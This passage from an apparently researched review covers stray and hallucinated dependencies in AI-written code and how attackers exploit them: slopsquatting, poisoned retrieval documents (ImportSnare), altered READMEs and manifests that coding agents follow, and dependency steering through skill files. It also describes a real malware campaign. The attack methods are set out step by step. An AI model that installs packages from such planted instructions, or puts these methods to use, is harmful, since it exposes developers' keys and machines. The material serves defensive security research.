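A program can also use a package that it doesn't need. Before the test, Vangala and Malik identified tasks that a language's standard library could handle alone. Claude Code still added at least one outside package in 91.8% of these tasks, averaged across the four languages. In Python, its programs loaded 99% of the packages it listed, so a tool that looks for unused dependencies would have found almost nothing. Codex added unnecessary packages much less often in Python and JavaScript, but it did so in more than half of the C++ tasks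 of this kind.

The gap between 91.8% here and 1.3% in Twist and Zhang's study probably reflects the type of work. Vangala and Malik's agents were building new projects with no packages in place, while most of the pull requests changed existing projects. The prompt's request for a dependency file and a README with "dependency explanations" may also have encouraged the agents to include something to explain. Vangala and Malik treat their error rates as lower bounds because a less detailed prompt should produce worse manifests. That is reasonable for missing packages but less convincing for unnecessary ones.

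Deciding that a package is unnecessary also takes some judgement, because adding a dependency is sometimes safer than avoiding one. In another of the tasks proposed for DepDec-Bench, an agent has to check a cryptographic signature. Singla and colleagues would accept a new dependency on an approved cryptography package and mark home-made cryptography as unsafe.

Each unnecessary package an agent lists can still bring in many others as transitive dependencies. In Vangala and Malik's JavaScript projects, an average of 11.4 packages were installed for each one listed, and one agent's three listed packages led to more than 140 installed. The ratio was about four to one in Java and two to one in Python. An earlier study, Vangala, Adibifar and colleagues' *AI-Generated Code Is Not Reproducible (Yet)* (2025), found that projects used 13.5 times as many packages at runtime as the agents had declared.

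The choice of packages also varies between runs. Vangala and Malik ran Claude Code three times on every task, and it never listed the same packages all three times. A developer who checks the packages in a generated project and then regenerates it will need to check them again.

None of these studies measures how many of the packages agents add to real projects are unnecessary, which would be the most useful number for a security team.

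### Why models leave stray code

Researchers have suggested several causes of stray code but have tested very few of them. Sabra and colleagues suggest that a model may miss unused code because finding it can require a view of the whole project, and models can take in only a limited amount of text at once. This explanation doesn't fit their own experiment very well. Each answer was a single file, averaging 27 to 83 lines depending on the model, so the model had everything it needed to identify unused variables.

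The order in which models write may be a better explanation. A model produces text from beginning to end, and Python imports normally come first. The model in the web-page example may have written `import PACKAGE_X` because similar scripts often import packages of that kind, then written a body that didn't need it. In a plain chat answer, it can't go back and delete the line.

*A Static Evaluation of Code Completion by Large Language Models* (Ding, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) provides some indirect evidence. In that study, older models from the CodeGen family wrote function bodies in files that already had their import lines. Only 0.1% to 0.25% of the completions introduced an unused import, compared with 9.4% for whole snippets in Zhong and colleagues' study. This fits the explanation, but we would expect a low rate anyway because programmers rarely put imports inside functions.

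Ding and colleagues also varied the temperature, a setting that makes a model's choices more random. Raising it from 0.2 to 0.8 increased the rate of unused imports from 0.14% to 0.25%. More random code is more likely to depart from the imports above it, but the other errors they tracked also became more common. None of these studies tested this directly by having models write the code first and the imports afterwards.

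The assistants in Liu and colleagues' study, some of which work as agents, committed thousands of unused imports. The writing order should matter less for agents because they can return to a file and edit it, but this ability evidently doesn't ensure that they remove unused imports.

Models may also copy these habits from their training data, since human projects contain plenty of unneeded code and packages. Vangala and Malik favour this kind of explanation for unnecessary packages, because Claude Code kept adding them even when the task required none. They didn't examine the training data, though, and Codex added few unnecessary packages in Python and JavaScript, which shows that the behaviour isn't inevitable.

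There is stronger evidence that models copy from the file they are completing. In Ding and colleagues' experiment with one mid-sized model, 14.1% of completions contained an unused variable when the existing code already had one, against about 1.7% when it didn't. Untidy files may differ from tidy ones in other ways, so copying may not explain the whole difference. Copying also can't be the main source of unused variables, since more than nine in ten of the completions with one came from files that had none before. The comparison excludes unused imports because an unfinished file may import a module before the code that uses it is written.

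Some stray code starts as a placeholder. The empty classes in Sabra and colleagues' data look like outlines that the models never filled in. Latendresse and colleagues found that all six of their models imported `myapp`, a made-up name for the user's own program. PyPI has a package called `myapp`, documented as a test library, so a developer who installs the missing import will get a stranger's package.

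Agents may also leave behind parts of abandoned attempts. An agent might install one package, fail to make it work, and switch to another but leave the first installed. There is little evidence on how often this happens, though it seems plausible and human developers do the same.

Unused code doesn't seem to build up over a chat conversation. Zhong and colleagues followed conversations in which the model revised the same code over at least five answers, and found no significant change in the rates of unused JavaScript variables or uncalled C++ functions. Agents, by contrast, usually edit files in place, and the packages they install stay on the machine between attempts.

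Vangala and Malik's experiment could have provided a better test, because their agents had up to ten chances to repair a program that failed, and they note that each repair is an opportunity to change the dependencies. But they don't report how many packages the repairs left behind. Abandoned repairs can't explain much of the 49% for JavaScript, because 84% to 96% of those programs worked at the first attempt, depending on the agent. In Java, Claude Code succeeded at the first attempt only 18% of the time, so leftovers from repairs would be easier to find there.

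## How does a reference to a missing or abandoned name become an attack?

An invented package name is harmless until someone registers it. After that, the `pip` command, which used to fail, downloads whatever that person has published, even though the script and the manifest haven't changed.

### How slopsquatting works

*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack on users of ordinary models. The attacker only needs to use the model as anyone else would, without changing it or its training data.

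An attacker asks a popular model common programming questions and notes which of the packages it names are missing from PyPI or npm. The attacker publishes a malicious package under one of those names. Later, a developer asks the same model a similar question and gets an answer containing that name. When the developer installs the package, its code can run immediately, through an install script or another route that needs no import.

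Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2025) point out in *Package Hallucinations* that checking whether a package exists stops working as a precaution once an attacker has registered the name. The attacker can also write convincing documentation for the package, which may fool a developer who looks more closely.

Developers are more likely to notice an invented package if their program relies on it. The model has probably made up functions for it too, and the program will fail unless the attacker's package supplies them. The web-page script never calls PACKAGE_X, so developers don't get this warning.

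The word "slopsquatting" dates from April 2025. In *slopsquatting meets dependency confusion* (2025), Andrew Nesbitt, who builds tools for tracking open-source packages, recalls talking with Seth Larson, a security engineer at the Python Software Foundation, about the logs that registries keep of requests for missing packages. These logs would show which invented names developers were trying to install. Nesbitt said the attack needed a good name, and Larson suggested combining "slop", slang for careless AI output, with "squatting". The security researcher Bar Lanyado had already described the attack in 2023. Nesbitt adds that an attacker could use the same logs to choose which names to register, and that he has heard people call the logs "toxic waste".

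A package can also be missing from the public registry but exist in a company's private one. In 2021, the researcher Alex Birsan showed that installation tools could mistake a public package for a private one with the same name. He registered the names of private packages on public registries and got his code into more than 35 companies, including Apple and Microsoft. Nesbitt suggests that a model might learn private names from leaked code and recommend them to developers at the company that owns the code, who would install an attacker's public package by mistake. He calls this speculative and knows of no case where it has happened.

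### How often models invent package names

Spracklen and colleagues provide the usual baseline. In early 2024, they had 16 models write 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code. About half the prompts were Stack Overflow questions, and a model wrote the rest from descriptions of popular packages. The researchers collected package names from any install commands in the answers, and also asked each model which packages its code needed and which would suit the original task. They counted a name as hallucinated if it was missing from the registry's list for 10 January 2024.

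The models named packages 2.23 million times, and 19.7% of those mentions were hallucinations. The rate averaged 5.2% for the three commercial models, all from OpenAI, and 21.7% for the open ones. Together, the models produced 205,474 different invented names.

An invented name is more useful to an attacker if the model will produce it again. Spracklen and colleagues tested this by taking 500 prompts that had led to an invented package and running each ten more times. The same name appeared in all ten runs for 43% of the prompts and in none for 39%. Restricting the models to their most likely words didn't reduce the overall rate of invented names, which suggests that such a name is often the model's most likely answer and not a random error. But 81% of the invented names were each produced by only one of the 16 models, so a fake package would usually reach only one model's users.

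Only 13.4% of the invented Python names were within one or two characters of a real package's name, and nearly half differed by six or more, so most weren't simple misspellings. npm blocks new names that closely resemble existing ones, but a similar rule would miss most invented names. Another 8.7% of the invented Python names belonged to real JavaScript packages. Just 0.17% belonged to packages that had since been deleted from PyPI, though the researchers had expected many.

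Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, repeated the experiment in April 2026 with the same prompts and five newer models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2. The models produced 199,840 answers. The fourth version of the paper, from November 2026, replaces all the earlier figures. Churilov had originally compared the names with package lists from 2025, and had counted some correct imports as errors because the import name differed from the package name, as with Pillow and `PIL`. For the fourth version, Churilov checked every name against the live registries, in two rounds and by two methods, and each model's rate fell by about a fifth.

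The corrected rate of invented packages ranges from 3.6% of package mentions for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 5.0% for GPT-5.4-mini. Between 2.2% and 3.4% of all answers contained at least one invented package. Every model had a higher rate in Python than in JavaScript, whereas in 2024 the average rate was higher in JavaScript.

These rates are close to those of the commercial models in 2024, when the best, GPT-4 Turbo, had a rate of 3.59%. The one open model, DeepSeek V3.2, had a rate of 4.8%, so Churilov concludes that the gap between leading open and commercial models has closed. It hasn't closed for the small models that people run on their own computers. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested eight models, some of them very small, and found an average rate of 24.7% for Python.

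Although the two studies used matching prompts, they collected package names differently, which makes their results harder to compare. Spracklen and colleagues got many of their names by asking the models to list packages, and collected nearly four per code sample. Churilov took names only from install commands and import statements, which works out to about 0.7 per answer. Asking directly for packages can greatly change the share of names that don't exist. In Li and Gao's tests of GPT-4o-mini, 8.4% of the Python packages it named didn't exist when they asked ordinary programming questions, compared with 37.1% when they explicitly asked for a package. Testing both generations of models with a single method might therefore show more improvement than these studies do, or none.

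Churilov's rates may also be too low for current use. The prompts have been public since January 2025, so the newer models may have trained on them. Spracklen and colleagues found that models invented more names when the subject was recent, but even the newest prompts concern packages and questions that were popular in 2023. On the other hand, Churilov tested only plain answers, and the rates may be too high for coding agents, which can look up a package before recommending it.

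All five models invented the same 104 names, 88 of them for PyPI and 16 for npm. These made up about 5% of the distinct names in the study but 42% of the mentions of invented names (2,699 of 6,363). An attacker who registered one of them could reach users of several companies' models at once. Churilov suggests that the models learned the names from the same tutorials and posts, which often call a package by an informal name.

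An outsider can register only some of these names. Four of the npm names are in a section of the registry that belongs to an organisation, where only its members can publish. PyPI's security team told Churilov that its rules left 41 names on the earlier, longer list open to registration. The team didn't say which ones, so it's unknown how many of them are on the corrected list.

### Why some published rates are much higher

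Security companies often quote higher rates, usually because they count something else. *State of Dependency Management 2025* (Plate and Compagna, 2025), a report by the security company Endor Labs, gives the best-known figure: 34% of the dependency versions recommended by AI coding agents don't exist in the registries. If an AI agent recommends version 9.9 of `requests`, the package is real and only the version is invented. The installation fails, but an attacker can't exploit the mistake by registering a name, because only the maintainers of `requests` can publish a new version of it.

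Others can easily lose the distinction when they repeat the figure. Supply & Demand Chain Executive's *The Hidden Dependency Risk of AI-Written Code* says that about 34% of suggested dependencies "didn't exist at all in public registries". That rate would be about seven times Churilov's highest, and all of those dependencies would be potentially open to slopsquatting.

Sonatype's *2026 State of the Software Supply Chain* (2026) gives a rate of 27.76%, also for a different task. Sonatype's *Making AI Software Development Safe at Machine Scale* says the company analysed 36,870 recommendations from GPT-5 for upgrading existing dependencies. Here too the model can fail by inventing a version of a real package. Compare the Cloud, a technology news site, reports that Sonatype later tested newer models and found a rate of about one in 16. The rate may be lower partly because newer models more often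 recommend no change, which gives them fewer chances to invent anything.

The measured rate of missing package names also depends on what counts as missing. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* reports that its rate of 24.7% would have been 32.3% if the researchers had counted Python's own modules as missing packages.

*Names Can Hurt* (2026) uses a broader definition. Its detector flagged 179 (21.7%) of 823 package names from models running on local computers. About half of the flagged names were missing from PyPI. The rest existed but had suspicious registry details. The most common of these was the import name of Pillow, which accounted for 36 flags. Counting only missing names would roughly halve the rate. It would also leave out the more urgent cases, where someone already controls the name, though suspicious details don't prove that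 a package is harmful.

| Source | What counts as an error | Models | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spracklen and colleagues | Package missing from the registry | 3 commercial models, 2024 | 5.2% |
| Spracklen and colleagues | Package missing from the registry | 13 open models, 2024 | 21.7% |
| Churilov | Package missing from the registry | 5 models, April 2026 | 3.6–5.0% |
| *Names Can Hurt* | Package missing, or present with suspicious details | Local models, 2026 | 21.7% |
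| Plate and Compagna | Version missing from the registry | Coding agents, 2025 | 34% |
| Sonatype | Hallucinated upgrade recommendation | GPT-5 | 27.8% |

The relevant rate for slopsquatting is the share of package names that are missing and could be registered by an outsider. None of these sources measures exactly that. Churilov's figure is the closest, but it is somewhat too high because the registries would refuse some of the names.

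### How many invented names does anyone register?

Churilov also checked what had happened to the invented names by November 2026. Within about six months, 25 of the 2,282 names, or 1.1%, had been registered. One of the 25 had contained malware, which npm had removed. Two were empty, and one described itself as a name reservation. Churilov didn't inspect the contents of the other 22. Some may belong to researchers or defenders who registered the names so that attackers couldn't, and others may be new projects with a plausible name.

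Suppose developers receive 1,000 package mentions from models like these. If 4% are hallucinated, 40 mentions name a package that doesn't exist. If people register 1% of those names within six months, 0.4 of the 40 mentions will by then lead to a stranger's package, which is one in every 2,500 mentions overall. If only one registration in 25 is malicious, one mention in 62,500 will lead to a malicious package. This last figure assumes that all 22 uninspected packages are harmless.

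The calculation makes several other assumptions:

- Registered names turn up in answers as often as unregistered ones.
- The models keep suggesting the same names for six months.
- Attackers haven't already registered the name when the model first suggests it. If they have, the study counts the package as real, so the calculation misses it.

The result is also a rate of exposure, not of infection, because developers don't install every package a model mentions.

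The first assumption is the weakest. Attackers have good reason to choose common names, and the 104 shared names are much more common than the others. Churilov's counts imply about 144,000 package mentions in total, and each shared name accounts for an average of 26 of them, or about one in 5,500. If attackers registered three of these names, they would expose more developers than the one in 2,500 that the calculation gives for all registrations together.

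An accident let Churilov test whether publishing invented names encourages people to register them. On 29 April 2026, Churilov sent the list of shared names privately to PyPI's security team and to Socket, a security company. The next day, Churilov accidentally uploaded the list to a public repository, and it remained public until 7 November. The other invented names had never been public, so they could serve as a comparison.

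The main test compared the shared names with names that four of the five models had invented, matched for length and frequency. None of the 87 published names in this comparison had been registered, compared with two of the 101 unpublished ones. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in registration rate (published minus unpublished) is −6.9 to +2.5 percentage points.

This is weak evidence that publication is safe. Registrations are so rare that, with groups of this size, the test could reliably detect only a jump from 1% to about 10.5%. If publication had doubled the rate to 2%, the test would probably have missed it. Few attackers may have seen the list, since the archived copy had 20 downloads and only one outsider is known to have copied the repository. Attackers also don't need a published list, because they can query the models themselves.

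At least 23 of the names that models suggest had hosted malware that the registries later removed. npm has replaced 13 of these packages with its own placeholders, which should keep attackers from using the names again. The other ten packages were on PyPI and are gone. Deleted packages may be a very small share of what models suggest, as they were in 2024, but attackers have already thought these names worth taking.

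### Names that people and agents have installed

The clearest evidence that developers install invented packages comes from harmless tests. *What is Slopsquatting?*, Durnas's article for the security company Aikido, describes one by Bar Lanyado, then at Lasso Security. Lanyado noticed that models kept recommending a nonexistent Python package called `huggingface-cli`. The real tool, from the AI company Hugging Face, is part of a package called `huggingface_hub`. Lanyado registered the invented name on PyPI in early 2024 and uploaded an empty package, which received more than 30,000 downloads in three months.

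Alibaba had copied the wrong install command into the instructions for one of its public projects. Anyone who followed them would have installed Lanyado's package without asking a model anything. Some of the 30,000 downloads may have come from instructions like these, so the figure doesn't show how many people acted directly on a model's advice. Either way, an attacker could have reached many machines with a single package name.

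`react-codeshift` spread almost entirely by copying. In *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, Eriksen traces the name to a change to a public repository on 17 October 2025. The change added 47 model-written "agent skills", which are files of instructions for coding agents. At least two included an instruction to run `react-codeshift` with `npx`, an npm command that downloads and runs a package in one step. No package with that name existed. The model seems to have combined the names of two real tools, `jscodeshift` and `react-codemod`.

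By January 2026, the name was in 237 repositories. About 100 were copies of the original repository with the file in the same place, and one user had copied the file into more than 30 of their own projects. Somebody had translated the instructions into Japanese and left the command unchanged. Eriksen, who works for Aikido, registered the name on 14 January, before an attacker could.

The new package had about 74 downloads on the first day and between one and four on each of the next five. Eriksen says that packages nobody wants usually get 60 to 100 downloads on the first day, from scanners and services that copy the registry, and then none. He concludes that the later downloads came from agents following the instructions. This is plausible, but a few curious people would produce the same numbers. None of the repositories was prominent, and nobody was harmed.

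In this case a model only had to invent the name once. The rates in the previous sections measure how often a model makes a new mistake, so they don't count mistakes that people copy from one project to another. The instructions were also stray references that a dependency check would miss, since `npx` can run a package that no manifest lists.

Documentation has also contained commands for missing packages. In *npx Confusion*, Eriksen describes following the instructions for MikroORM, a database library, in July 2025 and getting an npm error because the package in the command didn't exist. If an attacker had registered that name, `npx` would have prompted him to install the package, and Eriksen admits he would have said yes.

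Durnas reports that an npm package called `unused-imports` was malware, and npm has since put it under a security hold. The genuine tool, which finds unused imports in JavaScript, is called `eslint-plugin-unused-imports`, a name that a model or a person could easily shorten. In early February 2026, `unused-imports` was still getting 233 downloads a week. Durnas thinks the package may have been deliberate slopsquatting but says that Aikido can't prove what the attacker intended. The downloads could also have come from old documentation or from projects that already listed the package.

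Attackers have put malware under names that models suggest, and people have installed packages that models invented. Neither Durnas nor Churilov traces an infection to a model's recommendation.

### Domains, GitHub accounts and build plugins

Li and Gao studied eleven threats from generated code, including invented packages. They grouped the threats by whether the model had invented something, recommended something with a known flaw, or relied on outdated information. They gave about 439,000 prompts to GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o-mini and two versions of Llama 3.1. All four models are now old, so the rates matter less than the ways each kind of reference could fail.

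Someone has to register the domain in a web address and keep paying for it. Between 1.7% and 3.4% of the domains in the generated code, depending on the model, were unregistered or had expired. If an attacker buys such a domain and a web page loads a script from it, the attacker's code runs in visitors' browsers. GPT-4o-mini supplied one address whose domain had once belonged to the makers of a JavaScript package. The domain had lapsed and was for sale, but the package still had 433 downloads a week.

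Many broken addresses are less dangerous. For 13% to 23% of the outside scripts, stylesheets and similar resources, the domain was in use but the file was missing. An outsider can't take over a domain that still has an owner, so the page only loses a feature. Li and Gao also found hundreds of links that used public services to load files from npm packages that didn't exist. An attacker can register the missing package, and the service will then deliver the attacker's file from its own trusted domain.

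The address of code on GitHub begins with the name of the account that owns it. Between 5.8% and 18% of the accounts that the models named were missing. Newer models make similar mistakes with projects too recent for them to know well. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (Spira, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports that models named the wrong owner for 92% of recently popular repositories.

The highest rates were for build plugins. GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for building and testing software, can download plugins from other people's repositories and run them during a build. Between 70% and 96% of the plugins that the models recommended didn't exist. An outsider could take over only 15% to 35% of the missing ones, since the others were mostly under accounts that already had an owner. A build that refers to a missing plugin fails immediately, so developers are likely to notice the mistake unless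 an attacker has created the plugin first.

When a GitHub account changes its name, GitHub redirects requests from the old name to the new one. But anyone can then register the old name, which breaks the redirection and makes old references lead to that person's code. Li and Gao found that fewer than 1% of the recommended plugins relied on a redirection, and the old account names were all still taken when they checked. On npm, the owner of a deleted package may publish it again with completely different code.

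An attacker can also buy a name that is still in use. The website polyfill.io supplied scripts that gave old browsers the features they needed to display newer web pages, and sites loaded these scripts with a script tag. By 2024, current browsers had most of these features built in, so many sites no longer needed the tag, but their owners had left it in. A company called Funnull bought the domain in February 2024. By June, the domain was sending malicious code to some visitors, mainly on mobile phones, and redirecting them to other sites. More than 100,000 websites still loaded scripts from it.

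The owners of those websites hadn't installed an update or changed any code. A lockfile can hold an installed package at one version, but it doesn't control what an ordinary script tag loads. When someone visits the page, the browser requests the script from the domain, unless it has a saved copy, and runs whatever it receives. People, not models, had added the polyfill.io tags. But the tags also appeared in years of tutorials and example pages, and a model that learned from those could add one to a new page that doesn't need it.

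## How are models led to include a package that looks harmless?

Slopsquatting relies on mistakes that models make on their own. In dependency steering, an attacker publishes a package and then influences what a model reads so that the model chooses that package. The attacker may control only the package's description, the documents the model looks up, or the standing instructions it follows in every task. The attack doesn't require poisoned training data.

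### Package descriptions written to attract models

A coding agent that needs a specialised package may have seen little about it in training. It then has to judge the package by its registry page and its README (the introductory file that comes with it), both of which the package's author writes. People choose packages from the same pages, so misleading descriptions are not new. But Pezo (2026), in *Claude adds malware to crypto agent*, points out that attackers can test a misleading description on a model before they use it. Anyone can query the models that developers use and see whether they recommend a package.

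Pezo works for ReversingLabs, a company that searches registries for malware. The article describes a campaign the company calls PromptMink. On 28 February 2026, a commit to `openpaw-graveyard`, an automated cryptocurrency trading program, added an npm package called `@solana-launchpad/sdk`. The commit listed Claude Opus, one of Anthropic's models, as a co-author. The program seems to have been an entry in a programming contest for Solana, a cryptocurrency network.

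`@solana-launchpad/sdk` offered functions for cryptocurrency projects and contained no malicious code. But it depended on `@validate-sdk/v2`, so anyone who installed the first package also got the second. `@validate-sdk/v2` posed as a tool for checking data, but it searched the machine for files that often hold passwords and keys and sent them to the attackers. On a machine that runs a trading program, those files can give access to a cryptocurrency wallet. Later versions also copied the source code of whole projects and let the attackers log in remotely. Pezo doesn't identify anyone who lost money.

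Splitting the attack between two packages made it much harder to stop. ReversingLabs detected an earlier inner package, `@hash-validator/v2`, in September 2025, and npm removed it on 7 October. The attackers republished the code that day as `@validate-sdk/v2`, then released a new version of `@solana-launchpad/sdk` that depended on it. They made a similar swap on 20 November, when another security company, JFrog, published a report on part of the campaign. The outer packages stayed on npm and kept whatever reputation they had built up.

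The attackers also made the inner package hard to notice. Most of the outer packages' other dependencies were popular and genuine, such as `axios`, which programs use to make web requests. The payload was originally JavaScript, scrambled to make it hard to read, but the packages were still detected. In February 2026, the attackers moved the payload into an executable file, and the inner package grew from 5.1 kilobytes to about 85 megabytes. Pezo says this also hid the code from models, which can't easily read such files. Over seven months, ReversingLabs linked 60 packages and more than 300 versions to the campaign, nearly all of them on npm.

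### Why did the model choose it?

ReversingLabs found the commit, the co-author line and the chain of dependencies in public records. It has much less evidence about why the package ended up in the commit. The co-author line shows that Claude Opus took part in the change, but not who suggested the package. The developer may have asked for it by name, or the model may have found it on npm and chosen it based on its description. A log of the session would show which happened, but Pezo doesn't cite one.

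Pezo infers that the attackers were targeting coding agents from the number of packages and the boasts in their READMEs about how well each one worked. The article says that agents "might have been" the real targets, but the Q&A at the end presents this as fact. The descriptions may instead be detailed and enthusiastic because models wrote them, and models often write that way. The attackers used models to write much of the campaign's code, and one README still contained a model's question about whether to disguise the README as well. Such descriptions could also attract people.

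The other known user of `@solana-launchpad/sdk` was also an AI agent. In January 2026, a bot called Zora announced on Moltbook, a site where agents post about their work, that it had created a cryptocurrency. Zora later commented that the package had a function it needed, which suggests it chose the package because it seemed suited to the task.

Pezo also says the group's packages have fooled agents more successfully than people. The article supports this with two cases and no count of human users. Agents that post about their work, and commits that name a model, are easier to find than a developer who quietly installs a package. The cases show that such a package can get into an agent's work, but not that agents are easier to fool than people.

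ReversingLabs attributes PromptMink to Famous Chollima, a hacking group linked to North Korea. It cites the group's usual interest in cryptocurrency developers, its choice of web host for the servers that received stolen data, similar addresses on those servers, and the months of work put into a single package. The most persuasive evidence is that some of the packages overlap with campaigns researchers had already tied to North Korea, since many criminals target cryptocurrency and anyone can use the same web host. The malware was new and didn't come from any of the group's known tools.

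### Poisoned documents

An attacker who controls only a package's description needs the model to come across it. Models seldom choose obscure packages when a famous one will do. In *ImportSnare*, Ye, Su and Qian (2025) asked DeepSeek V3 100 times to complete a line importing a machine learning package. It chose scikit-learn every time, and GPT-4o did so 98 times.

Documents added to a prompt can change which packages a model includes. Many coding tools search a database or the web for relevant material and add the results to the prompt, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. This helps models use libraries that have changed since their training. It therefore makes sense for a model to follow the documents over what it learned in training, but it cannot reliably distinguish a genuine recommendation in them from a planted one.

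ImportSnare is an attack on such systems. Ye and colleagues assumed that the attacker could add documents to the database but couldn't change the model or see users' questions. They took ordinary code samples and added a short string to each that made the search system rank the sample higher for likely questions. They also added a comment recommending the attacker's package over a well-known library. They used 80% of their programming questions to prepare these documents and kept the rest for testing.

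The tests used 21 package names in Python, Rust and JavaScript on six models: GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek V3, DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. An attack succeeded if the attacker's package appeared in an import statement, even if the code never used it. The success rate ranged from 0% to 96%, depending on the package and the model.

Only 12 of the 126 combinations of package name and model had a success rate above 50%, and nine of those were in Rust. The paper's abstract gives a rate of over 50% for popular libraries such as `matplotlib` and `seaborn`, which make charts, but the rate varied by model. The fake package `matplotlib_safe` got into 68% of GPT-4o-mini's answers, 10% of GPT-4o's and 3% of GPT-4 Turbo's. The test sets were also small. The published rates imply 15 questions for `seaborn` and eight for `requests`.

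The package name `malware_seaborn` appeared in 20% to 53% of answers, depending on the model, even though it would alarm most people. A misspelling of `requests` failed completely on five of the six models, probably because they corrected it. Attackers have long exploited people's typing mistakes, but a correctly spelled name with a reassuring ending seems to work better on models.

Ye and colleagues compared the full attack with simpler ones on GPT-4o-mini. A plain recommendation, without the string that raised the document's ranking, put `matplotlib_safe` into 19% of answers, against 68% for the full attack. The same recommendation combined with an older method of raising the ranking reached 39%. For the science library `scipy`, the plain recommendation succeeded slightly more often than the full attack, at 29% against 24%, but the difference is only one test question.

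These results depend on favourable conditions for the attacker. In the `matplotlib` test, an average of 7.4 of the ten documents the model received contained the attack. The poisoned documents made up only 0.15% of the database, but they included every relevant document that the researchers' sample questions had retrieved. An attacker would find it much harder to poison most of the results of a web search. In JavaScript, where fewer than three of the ten documents contained the attack, success rates did not exceed 16%. Ye and colleagues attribute this to the many ways JavaScript programs can load a library, but the smaller number of poisoned documents could explain it just as well.

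The researchers had also tuned the documents for the search model used in their main tests. When they tried three others, the success rate for a fake scikit-learn package fell from 45% to 13% with one and to zero with the other two. But the attack on `matplotlib` began to have more effect once about 3% of the relevant documents were poisoned, so an attacker may not need to fill the search results with poisoned documents.

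Ye and colleagues also got the coding tools Copilot and Cursor to suggest a malicious package, but they gave examples without success rates. They knew of no real attack of this kind when they published.

### Setup instructions and newer agents

Agents also read documents that come with a project, including its README and manifest. A developer who tells an agent to set up a downloaded project is asking it to follow those documents. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (Bagmar and Saraf, July 2026) tests what happens when an attacker has altered them. It covers much newer models than ImportSnare did, in four working tools: Claude Code, Copilot CLI, Codex CLI and Cursor.

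The test projects contained working code, with changes only to files like the README, the manifest or a build file. Each agent got the same request to read the files, install the dependencies and check that the program loaded. The request didn't mention security. The problem counted as caught only if the agent avoided or reported it before installing the package, because a warning afterwards may come too late.

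The table covers four of the attacks and gives the number of runs in which the agent caught each one. A plausible variant is a name such as `azurecore` when the real package is `azure-core`. For the attacks in the last two columns, the project's files included an instruction to use an additional registry that the attacker controlled.

| Tool and model | Misspelled name | Plausible variant | Outside registry named in README | Extra registry listed in manifest |
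| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code, Opus 4.8 | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 29 of 30 | 19 of 30 | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Code, Haiku 4.5 | 30 of 30 | 23 of 30 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Copilot CLI, Opus 4.8 | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Copilot CLI, Sonnet 4.6 | 30 of 30 | 25 of 30 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Codex CLI, GPT-5.5 | 30 of 30 | 29 of 30 | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
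| Codex CLI, GPT-5.3-codex | 30 of 30 | 29 of 30 | 0 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Codex CLI, GPT-5.4-mini | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 0 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Cursor, automatic choice | 29 of 30 | 2 of 30 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

The agents were good at spotting wrong names but poor at spotting untrustworthy sources. Companies often run private registries, so an instruction to use an additional one looks routine. If the registry is altered, the package can even have the right name.

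Detection depended on the coding tool as well as the model. When the attacker's registry was on the developer's own machine, Opus 4.8 caught the attack in all ten runs in Claude Code but in only nine of 30 in Copilot CLI. Bagmar and Saraf think this is because Claude Code pauses for approval before it runs a command, which gives the model a chance to act on anything suspicious it has found. In some of the runs where Opus caught the attack, it downloaded the package without installing it, unpacked it and found code that searched for passwords. With an outside registry, Copilot CLI did better. Sonnet 4.6 caught the attack every time in Copilot CLI and never in Claude Code.

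In one attack, the program failed with an error message that told the agent to install a particular package. All nine combinations rejected this attack in every run. The agents treated the unexpected error message with suspicion but followed similar instructions in a README or a manifest. Bagmar and Saraf also cite an experiment by Qu and colleagues, in which direct malicious instructions never worked against strong defences, while the same payload in documentation got through 11.6% to 33.5% of the time.

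Most of the tests on registries had only ten runs, so small differences between the tools mean little. The tests also concern packages that a project's documents already call for, so they don't show how often a current agent would add a steered package to code it writes from scratch.

### Skills and rule files

Skills, like the ones that spread the invented name `react-codeshift`, give a coding agent standing instructions, as do rule files in editors such as Cursor. Developers use them to tell an agent which libraries and conventions a team prefers, so a line about choosing a package is normal. Agents load these files automatically, so a single malicious one can affect many tasks. The attacker only has to get developers to adopt the file, for instance through a marketplace or a project template.

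Liu, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Me, Import This*, introduced the term "dependency steering" for attacks through such files. They measured success with what they call the targeted hallucination rate. Take a skill S and a set Q of harmless programming prompts. For each prompt q, the model M writes an answer, M(S, q). Deps is the set of all packages named in that answer's import statements, install commands and manifest entries. The rate is the average probability that the attacker's package P is in that set:

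```
THR(S) = (1 / |Q|) × Σ Pr[ P ∈ Deps(M(S, q)) ],  summed over every q in Q
```

In the main tests, each model answered each prompt once, so the rate is simply the percentage of answers that included the package.

An attack can count as a success even if the answer never uses the package. If an attacker owned PACKAGE_X, the web-page script would count, although nothing in it calls the package, and so would an answer with an install command and no import. This measure is sensible for a payload that runs during installation or when Python starts, but it overstates the danger of one that runs only when the package is imported or called. "Hallucination" is a slightly misleading word for such a package, because the attacker may already have registered it.

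Liu, Hsu and colleagues tested five open models that are small by current standards: Llama 3.1 8B, Phi-4-mini and three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder. They took the Python tasks related to `requests` from Spracklen and colleagues' collection, used them as prompts, and tried to make the models include a package called `awesome_request`.

The researchers compared three ways of altering a harmless skill. The simplest was to recommend the package openly. In the second, a program searched through a fixed set of changes to the wording and layout. In their own method, a language model wrote an extra passage, typically in the style of a company security policy, and revised it based on the target model's responses. They used 90% of the prompts to develop the attack and 10% to test it.

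| Model | Popular-package prompts: open recommendation | Popular-package prompts: full method | Stack Overflow prompts: open recommendation | Stack Overflow prompts: full method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
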